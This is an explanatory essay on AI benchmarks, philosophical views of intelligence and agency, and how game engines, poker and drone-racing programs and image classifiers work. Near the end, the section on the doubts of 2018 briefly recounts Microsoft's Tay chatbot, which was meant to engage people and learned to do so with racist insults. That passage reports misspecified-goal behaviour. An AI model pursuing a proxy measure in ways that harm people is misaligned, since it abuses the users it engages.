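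The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores systems on efficiency. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The person is the second-best of ten first-time players. Beating that person earns no extra credit, so a perfect score requires doing at least as well as that person on every level.

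In March the best of the leading models scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. By July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in results from December, though only with a special test setup.

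A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the game and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the higher figure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it when it became too long.

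Some harnesses provide the kind of developer-supplied skill that Chollet warned about. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness hand-built for one game, scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A better memory is different because it helps in any game, and people rely on their own memory in everything they do. The 99.9% score is therefore reasonable evidence about the whole system, though the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models.

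Developers can also raise a model's skill at a task by training it on similar tasks. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor at a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but as The Decoder notes, his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

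Even a perfect score on ARC Prize's puzzles would not prove that a model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as the ability to learn and reason as broadly as people do. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself makes this point, because its puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. But the same models also write software and work on mathematical problems, which makes them far more general than any chess program. Narrow programs are therefore no longer typical of the most capable machines.

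### Superintelligent at one thing

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg separate intelligence from generality. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires. A desire, in their sense, is a disposition to act and need not involve any feeling. An agent is general if its desires can direct its behaviour in many different situations. AlphaZero's only desire is to arrange the pieces into a winning position, and it does that better than any human, so they call it superintelligent with regard to that goal. Cats, by contrast, are very general but not superintelligent.

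Jebari and Lundborg think people underrate machines by crediting them with broader aims than they have. They say a thermostat desires only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, which it does reliably. It looks stupid for leaving the blinds open on a hot day only if we assume that its aim is a comfortable room. They use the same account to argue that AlphaZero could not develop broader desires by itself.

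The published version of their article cites Legg and Hutter in support but misquotes their definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve "its goals" instead of "goals". The extra word changes whether AlphaZero counts as intelligent. An agent with one goal could satisfy the altered definition by achieving that goal in many settings, but the original requires success at many different goals, and AlphaZero would do very badly at that. AlphaZero also doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind that far surpasses the best human minds across many general domains.

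Another objection is that this use of the word would let a rock count as superintelligent. If a rock had the goal of never doing anything, it would achieve that goal almost everywhere, and better than any person, since people have to eat and sleep. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that rocks have no desires. But they do attribute a desire to thermostats, and a thermostat is surely better than any person at switching on a machine at an exact temperature, so by their definition it is superintelligent too.

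It would be clearer to call AlphaZero "superhuman at chess" than "superintelligent". Nobody disputes the first description, and it does not suggest that arguments about superintelligence, which usually assume great generality, apply to a program that plays board games. Jebari and Lundborg's main point, that skill and range can vary independently, does not depend on the word "superintelligent".

### Agency without intelligence

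The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes nearly the opposite view, that AI systems act successfully without intelligence. His *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) is about language models such as ChatGPT, which he says do not think, reason or understand but process the statistical form of text. Part of his evidence was that ChatGPT could summarise the *Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student but failed when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter.

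Floridi nevertheless considers these systems agents. A sea wave affects the world but cannot learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT could improve its behaviour through training with feedback, and he thinks it did so without needing intelligence. "We have liberated agency from intelligence," he concluded. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, states the thesis more broadly, describing AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and has serious consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Floridi suggests there that people should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are.

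The blunders of 2023 are now much weaker evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Floridi could accept this and still deny that the model understood its proof, so better results alone will not refute him. But this also makes his thesis less important for questions of risk, because a machine could break into a computer network without understanding what it is doing.

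Others think current systems are intelligent, perhaps even generally intelligent. Live Science reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals, as Legg and Hutter define it, it is hard to argue that such a model has no intelligence.

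The philosopher Hong Yu Wong questions the other half of Floridi's thesis in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), counting Floridi among those who simply assume that artificial systems can act. On most philosophical theories, to act is to do something for a reason, and having reasons requires some intelligence or understanding. If those theories are correct, agency without intelligence is impossible, and Floridi has to either deny that artificial systems are agents or accept that they have some intelligence.

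Wong leaves open the possibility that AI systems are agents. Some philosophers think that even single-celled organisms can act in a primitive way without reasons, and perhaps machines can too. Wong asks for evidence both from how a system works inside and from how it behaves. Behaviour alone is unreliable evidence, because people readily see agency even in geometric shapes moving on a screen. But anyone who looks only for the internal structures of humans and animals may overlook unfamiliar kinds of agent. Part of the case for doubt was that ChatGPT did poorly on Chollet's original puzzles, but that is now out of date, since Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them, according to The Decoder.

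In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree, with seven dimensions that include having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats has a little agency. They understand intelligence as flexible problem-solving and argue that it developed together with agency, because acting and observing the results is one of the main ways to learn. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which played better as its designers removed human input and let it learn from its own games. They note that people do not usually consider image classifiers agents, because these programs only predict and categorise.

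If Chai and Railton are right, agency can exist with very little intelligence, as in the larva, but more sophisticated agency tends to come with intelligence. Floridi's complete separation of the two therefore looks doubtful for systems that plan and learn.

### Three claims about autonomy

The claim that autonomy does not require intelligence may mean that a machine can be autonomous without any intelligence, without general intelligence, or without human-like intelligence. The evidence for these claims differs.

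Landmines and thermostats show that a machine can work unsupervised without any intelligence, unless one accepts a definition by which a thermostat is superintelligent. Whether more capable machines also work without intelligence depends on how it is defined. Floridi thinks no AI system has any intelligence. McDermott thought Deep Blue had a little, and Deep Blue scores very low but above zero on Legg and Hutter's measure.

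A machine can be autonomous without general intelligence under each of these definitions. Deep Blue and AlphaZero do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure and have almost none of the ability to acquire new skills that Chollet considers essential. Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent but also specialised. The argument from chess to risk depends on autonomy being possible without general intelligence, but chess supports this only for tasks with few surprises.

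Whether autonomy requires human-like intelligence is a separate question, because a machine could have general intelligence and still work very differently from a person. Legg and Hutter's definition puts no limits on how an agent works inside. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every future that might follow, which no person could do. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Chollet's definition makes generality harder to separate from human-likeness, since he set out to measure a human-like form of general intelligence and based his original puzzles on knowledge close to what people have from birth. But a high score on his tests would not show that a machine had reached its answers the way a person does.

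## How chess and Go programs choose their moves

Deep Blue and AlphaZero could play superbly without general intelligence partly because a board game lets a program try out moves before making one. The rules determine the result of each move, so the program can follow thousands or billions of continuations and compare the positions they lead to. Programs differ mainly in how they choose which continuations to follow and how they score those positions.

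### Looking ahead

A game tree represents every way a game could continue from the current position. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has its own branches for the opponent's replies. No computer can follow the chess tree to the end of every game, so a program stops after a certain number of half-moves (turns by one player). It then applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for one side.

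The simplest evaluation function adds up the values of a player's pieces, perhaps 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, explains that good programs also measure factors like king safety and pawn structure, but normally give the piece total more weight.

The program then works backwards from these scores by the minimax rule. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and higher scores are better for White. After A, Black's replies lead to scores of 3 and 5. Black will choose 3, so A is worth 3. After B, Black's replies lead to −2 and 9, so B is worth only −2. White should play A, even though the highest score in the tree comes after B. In a deeper tree the program does the same at every level, taking the highest score when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is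 Black's.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that A is worth 3 and that one reply to B leads to −2, it can ignore every other reply to B, because Black already has a way to make B worse than A. The program tracks two numbers, alpha and beta, which are the scores White and Black can already be sure of. It stops searching any position that one of the players would avoid because of a better alternative. The order of the search matters, because if the program had looked first at the reply to B that leads to 9, it would have had to keep looking.

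Marsland gives the average number of moves in a chess position as about 35. To look four half-moves ahead, or two turns by each player, a program without pruning must score 35⁴ = 1,500,625 final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved how far pruning can reduce this if the program always examines the best move first. For W moves per position and an even number of half-moves D, the minimum is:

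2 × W^(D/2) − 1

With 35 moves available in each position, a search four half-moves deep reaches 2,449 final positions with perfect pruning, about 600 times fewer than without it. A search eight half-moves deep reaches about 3 million final positions with perfect pruning and 2.25 trillion without it. Pruning therefore lets a program look up to twice as far ahead with a similar amount of computation.

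No program prunes perfectly, because a program that always knew the best move would not need to search. But reasonable guesses about which moves are best can still avoid much of the search. Many programs try captures first, since a capture is often the best answer to a bad move, and then moves that worked well elsewhere in the tree.

Stopping at a fixed depth causes a different problem. If the last half-move is a queen taking a pawn, the count of pieces looks good even when the opponent can take the queen on the next turn. Programs therefore search a little further wherever captures are still possible. This precaution can still fail in a position Marsland describes, where Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting one pawn after another in the attacker's way. Each delay loses a pawn and uses up two half-moves. A program that looks eight half-moves ahead may give up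 four pawns and score the result as if the queen were safe, because the queen's capture lies beyond the limit of the search.

### Deep Blue and Stockfish

Deep Blue combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function of about 8,000 chess patterns. It had 480 chips designed for this work and could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), engineers supplied a framework for chess strategy, and the machine analysed many human games to develop its own version.

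Alpha-beta search works for any two-player game in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss, but Deep Blue's evaluation function and chips were useful only for chess. This explains Murray Campbell's remark that a slight change in the rules would have required a new system.

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, originally had much the same design and ran on ordinary computers. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could score positions in place of the handcrafted formula. Neural networks usually take much longer to calculate than a formula. But Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the program needs to update only part of the network after a typical move, because the move changes the position of only one or two pieces. The developers trained the network on millions of positions and the scores that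 moderately deep searches had given them.

In their tests, the network made Stockfish about 90 Elo points stronger. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half a point. A 90-point lead therefore gives an expected score of 63%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Stockfish's developers removed the handcrafted formula altogether in version 16.1. They kept alpha-beta search, so the program still searches ahead much as Deep Blue did, but it evaluates positions with a learned function.

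### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Alpha-beta search had much less success at Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so four half-moves lead to nearly four billion positions. Counting stones is also a poor way to judge who is winning, because a large group may be worthless if the opponent can surround it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist found successful rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn to judge them.

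DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks to propose moves and another to estimate which player would win. AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, and after training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then used almost the same method to train AlphaZero to play chess and shogi.

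AlphaZero has a single network for both jobs. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and a value between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. These guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the game tree one position at a time and explores some branches much more deeply than others. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe the search as a series of simulations, each of which works roughly as follows:

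1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree it has built so far until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds it to the tree.
3. The program passes the value back along the path and updates the average value of each move on it. The sign changes at every turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

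After many simulations, the program plays the move that it has tried most often.

During step 1 the program needs a rule for choosing which move to follow. It should favour moves that have done well so far or that the network considers promising, but also give some attention to moves it has hardly tried. The formula that DeepMind published with AlphaGo Zero does this by choosing the move with the highest value of:

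Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the move in the simulations so far.
- P is the probability that the network gave the move.
- n is the number of simulations that have tried the move.
- N is the total number of simulations that have tried any move from this position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

In this invented example, the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three possible moves, and c is 1.

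| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 79 | 0.6 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.250 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.283 |

The next simulation tries C because the program has tried it only twice, even though C has the lowest average and the network rated it poorly. If this simulation returns a value of −0.35, C's average drops to −0.15 and its total to about 0.10, so the program goes back to A. If it returns 0.95 instead, C's total rises to about 0.53 and the program keeps exploring C. The search can therefore correct the network's rating of a good move when that rating is too low.

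AlphaZero's training makes use of these corrections. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before each move. Afterwards the training procedure adjusts the network's settings to make the following quantity smaller, along with a penalty that discourages extreme settings:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v is the network's value for the position, π is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The sum covers all the moves. If the player to move went on to win but the network had valued the position at 0.2, the squared error is 0.64. A value of 0.8 would have reduced it to 0.04. If the search divided its simulations 80 to 20 between two moves and the network had given each move a probability of 50%, the sum contributes 0.69, against 0.50 if the network had also given them 80%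 and 20%.

The network learns to predict both who will win and which moves the search will choose. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would by itself, so the network can improve by copying the search, without human examples of good play. A better network then makes the next search more effective.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's training games. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. It used the same kind of network and nearly all the same settings for each game, although shogi is a larger game than chess and neither has the symmetry of Go.

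### The match with Stockfish

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in a 1,000-game match against the version of Stockfish that had won a leading computer championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the remaining 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

AlphaZero scored 57% of the points against Stockfish, a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish won only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

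*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier match of 100 games, played at one minute per move. Critics argued that this time limit put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In the longer match, each program therefore had three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. Both programs ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also used four specialised chips, so the number of positions per second does not fully measure how much computation each used.

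Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's result called into question the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess, but the result did not show that alpha-beta search is worse. Learned evaluation improved both alpha-beta search and the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero uses. The network added to Stockfish in 2020 raised its Elo rating by more than AlphaZero's earlier lead, although the two figures come from different playing conditions.

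### Strong chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a program's strength could come from the network alone. The team trained a network with 270 million adjustable settings to predict the scores that Stockfish gives to moves. For training data, they had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, 15 billion moves in all. Their program predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and plays the move with the highest chance, without searching the opponent's possible replies.

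The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It did not simply remember the answers, since nearly every chess game soon reaches positions nobody has played before. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, or that the two groups' ratings are not comparable.

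The second explanation is that the network had no way to stick to one plan when several moves all seemed certain to win, so it sometimes made aimless moves until it drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the program did not play entirely without search.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared existing programs with and without search. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs. "Network alone" means the program used its value network to compare the positions immediately after each legal move.

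| Program | Network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Search added 440 to 480 rating points to each program, enough to score more than 90% against the same program without search. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also depended on search for its skill, because the chess engine Stockfish had searched every position in its training data. That searching took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained this way needs a strong player to copy and is unlikely to become much better than that player. Self-play doesn't have this limit, so it could produce new abilities.

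### Engines, people and language models in 2026

Stockfish is the strongest alpha-beta chess program. Its developers say version 18 is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap computers, and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Version 19, which they also released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger. To train Stockfish's network, they used Leela, a descendant of AlphaZero, to score hundreds of billions of positions.

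General language models have been far weaker at chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 of them in 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves. Those trained to reason at length before answering won 45% of their games on average. The others won less than 1% and lost 72% by failing to follow the instructions for submitting a move.

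OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium reasoning setting. At a lower setting, its rating was about 758 against an engine of adjustable strength, only slightly above the Chess.com average. These results do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 play, because those models are much newer than o3.

Scores also depend on the form of the test. In the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, the much older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess when it was given the written record of each game. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave a badly written move in less than 1% of its answers, while Claude Opus did so in 14%. Such errors lower a model's score but don't show much about how well it understands chess.

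*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of Llama, a language model, that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. The general models had not received comparable training, so their type of network is not the main obstacle to playing well. For a general-purpose agent that can use a computer, downloading Stockfish and playing its moves is easier than training on chess. An agent's lack of skill at a task may therefore matter little if it can use a narrow program that has the skill.

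### What the method needs

Search, evaluation and self-play depend on convenient features of board games. The rules are exact, so a program can work out what would follow from a move without making it. If they were not, small errors in prediction could add up over a long sequence of moves. The rules also determine who won, so training has a clear target and nobody has to judge how good the play was. A program can practise almost without limit, since simulated games take few resources and losing one harms no one.

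Self-play also gives a program an equally strong opponent at every stage of training. This helps because a beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion. The program may still miss strategies that neither side tries, and people have beaten very strong Go programs with unusual play.

Both players in chess and Go can also see the whole position, a convenient feature that John Searle pointed out when he dismissed Deep Blue's achievement. Poker and drone racing help show which of these features are essential, because poker hides information and drone racing takes place in a physical world that no simulation reproduces exactly.

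### Poker

In poker, the value of an action depends on what other players think it means, so a program cannot simply assign each visible position a score and apply minimax. Opponents will learn to fold when a player bets only with good cards, and to call when the player bluffs too often.

A simplified example shows how to balance bluffs with other bets. Suppose the pot holds 100 and a player bets another 100. The opponent can fold or pay 100 to call, and a call wins if the bet was a bluff. If one bet in three is a bluff, a call gains 200 a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time. The average is zero, so the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. A good strategy therefore consists of probabilities for different actions, and the player has to act unpredictably.

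The computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built programs that learn such strategies. In January 2017 their program Libratus played two-player poker against each of four professionals over 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead in chips. In 2019 their program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Pluribus learned a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, then searched ahead during play, allowing for several ways its opponents might continue.

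Pluribus shows that the method can work without complete information. But poker, like chess and Go, has exact rules, a clear result and practice games that are easy to run. The hidden information is also limited. A player who has seen only their own two cards knows that any one opponent must hold one of 1,225 possible pairs. In a business negotiation, nobody can list everything the other side might know or want.

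### Drone racing

A racing drone must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Human pilots control theirs by radio while watching video from an onboard camera. A real crash can break the drone. A simulator can provide cheap practice, but it reproduces the air, the motors and the camera imperfectly.

Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, raced against human champions on an indoor track in 2022, and its developers published the results in 2023. It won several races and set the fastest time. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), this was the first champion-level performance by an autonomous drone. Swift's developers had trained its controller by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, and had used an external motion-tracking system to help correct its estimates of where it was.

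In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi banned such outside help. Under the rules described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and had to fly two laps of a 170-metre track. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main event for autonomous drones, then beat three human world champions in a knockout contest.

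According to Bahnam and colleagues, who built the Delft drone, one neural network found the gates in the camera's pictures. The drone combined the detected gates with readings from its motion sensor, a model of its own flight and a map of the track to estimate its position and speed. A second, very small network turned this estimate directly into motor commands 500 times a second.

The team trained the small network in a simulator, rewarding it for flying the course and penalizing it for crashing. To cope with the simulator's errors, they randomly varied physical properties such as motor strength and air resistance, many of them by 40% or 50%. The network had to learn to fly very different drones, which made it more likely to fly the real one. On its fastest lap, some measurements differed from the standard model's predictions by more than 30%, but the drone stayed under control. A program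 can therefore do without exact rules if its training covers a wide enough range of errors.

The victory was less decisive than it may sound. The organisers recorded no finishing times for the three champions in their races against the Delft drone, or for the drone itself in the final. Two other autonomous drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to people. The Delft drone was still very fast. It finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the best time its three opponents recorded in their other races was 19.71 seconds.

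Faster controllers were also less reliable. The team's most reliable controller took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of its 43 flights. The simulator predicted real lap times well but not real crash rates, because it did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in judging its position from pictures. Crash rates matter more for safety. In a separate race among four drones, the Delft machine came third because it had no way to avoid the others.

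*On Your Own* (2025), another study of drone racing, lists unsolved problems that include safety, races that mix people and machines, and transferring skills from simulators to real drones. Autonomous racing has also been harder with cars than with drones. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that in 2024 the best autonomous car in Abu Dhabi was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. The cars improved drastically the following season.

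### The doubts of 2018

When AlphaZero was new, several researchers quoted in Quanta Magazine doubted that the program's methods would be useful outside games. Pedro Domingos said, "Games are a very, very unusual thing." Brown thought that AI researchers had neglected hidden information, which most real strategic situations involve. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robots, pointed out that all the successes had come in settings that a computer could simulate perfectly.

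Brown's own work overcame the objection about hidden information, at least for poker. The drone races partly resolve Finn's objection, since flying around a mapped track did not require a perfect simulation. But Finn had also mentioned screwing on a bottle cap and performing surgery. Unlike drone racing, those tasks involve touch, and small errors in simulating touch matter much more.

Yoshua Bengio raised a related doubt, that a perfect model of a complex world is very different from one that a program has to learn. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned its own model of the consequences of moves and played as well as AlphaZero. This shows that a program can plan successfully without being given the rules, but MuZero still learned from a vast number of games with exact rules, and medicine and diplomacy cannot provide such easy practice.

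In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems often failed at even slightly modified versions of tasks they had mastered. They also hoped that methods like AlphaZero's would help to solve scientific problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but it learned from structures that scientists had already determined, not through self-play. Its success is evidence that narrow systems can be powerful, but not that AlphaZero's method transfers to scientific problems.

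The doubt about goals is still the hardest to answer. AlphaZero's designers could define success with only three numbers, −1, 0 and +1. A self-driving car must deliver its passenger promptly while obeying the law and protecting people's lives, and its designers have to decide how much each matters. A poorly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Domingos gave the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that was meant to engage people and learned to do so effectively with racist insults.

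Poker and drone racing don't test this problem, because chips and lap times measure success as clearly as checkmate does. Some useful work also has clear measures. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a formal proof is valid, which makes reinforcement learning practical for training language models in programming and mathematics. There is no comparable score for running a school, and no simulator can show how its pupils will turn out.

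## How image classifiers decide, and when they act alone

An image classifier depends on people's labels, both in training and in any test of its accuracy, because no rule determines what a photograph shows. A chess program can learn from its own games without such labels, since the rules of chess determine who won.

### Learning from labelled pictures

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A classifier passes these numbers through a layered neural network. In a convolutional network, the dominant type in the 2010s, each unit in the first layer receives a small patch of the picture and produces a high number if the patch contains a particular simple pattern, such as an edge. The next layers combine edges into corners and curves, and later ones combine those into larger features, such as wheels or eyes. The network learns these features,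 without anyone choosing them, because they help it match the labels on its training pictures.

The last layer gives each category a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(category) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

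*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* lists eight well-known classifiers that all end this way, each with 1,000 categories. The probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of the categories fits, so a dog-breed classifier will assign a breed even to a picture of a teapot.

Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into three categories. To keep the arithmetic short, its last layer receives only two features, a red edge and a downward-pointing corner. Both have the value 1 in a photograph of a give-way sign.

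| Category | Weight for red edge | Weight for corner | Score | Probability | Probability after one adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Give way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Speed limit | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The classifier's first answer, "stop", is wrong. The training procedure measures the error as −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, which is 1.41 here. A probability of 0.99 would have made it only 0.01. The procedure then changes each weight in the last layer by:

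learning rate × feature × (target − probability)

The target is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.5, both give-way weights rise by 0.38, both stop weights fall by 0.33 and both speed-limit weights fall by 0.05. The classifier now gives the right answer, and the error drops to 0.60. The procedure also adjusts the features by working backwards through the earlier layers.

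This single step raised the give-way weights for a red edge and for the corner by the same amount, although stop signs have red edges too. The classifier needs pictures of stop signs to correct that. If something irrelevant, such as a certain background, always appears with a label in the training pictures, nothing in the procedure prevents the classifier from relying on it. Real training therefore uses very small steps and a great many varied pictures. The network that won the best-known image recognition contest in 2012 had 60 million adjustable settings, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

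### The contests behind the word "superhuman"

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) made an early claim that machines could see better than people. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, they averaged the predictions of several networks, each of which received the pictures processed differently. They reported that on German traffic signs the method "outperforms humans by a factor of two".

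The test had 12,630 pictures of 43 types of traffic sign. *Total Recall* (2018) gives human accuracy on it as 98.84%, and *Localized Traffic Sign Detection with Multi-scale Deconvolution Networks* (2018) gives the networks' accuracy as 99.46%. The networks therefore made about half as many mistakes as people, roughly 68 compared with 147, but the difference is only about 80 pictures, some of them just 15 pixels across. The test also left out most of what a driver does with signs. Each picture already showed a sign close up, so neither the people nor the networks had to find it in a busy street, and neither had to decide how to respond.

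The other famous comparison used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest with 1,000 categories. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains that the contest's "top-5" rule counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five most confident guesses. In 2012 a convolutional network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 16.4%, while the next best team had 26.2%. In 2014 Google's winning network had an error rate of 6.7%.

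The contest's organisers also had a trained annotator classify a small sample of the pictures. The annotator's error rate was about 5.1%, roughly 1.7 percentage points lower than that of Google's network. In 2015 Microsoft's ResNet reached 3.57% on the full test, and people began to call image classifiers superhuman.

The "human" figure in that comparison came from one person, who had to choose among 1,000 names that included dozens of dog breeds. Scores on such a test depend a lot on memory for obscure categories, and most people who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart have normal eyesight.

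The labels were also too unreliable to support a comparison as close as 5.1% against 3.57%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the 2012 validation pictures, which are commonly used to compare classifiers. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from several categories. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper was taken by a wildlife biologist in Utah and showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had earlier found that for nearly 40% of the pictures, people chose some other label at least as often as the official one.

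A program could score well despite such errors, partly because it had five guesses, and it may also have learned to reproduce the errors. Volkov and colleagues note that when a picture contains several objects, its label usually comes from the search query that retrieved it rather than from the picture itself. A network trained on a million such pictures can learn patterns in the labelling that a person new to the collection doesn't know. The relabelling gives this explanation some support, because it raised the accuracy of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2 points but that of general models, which handle both text and pictures, by five or six.

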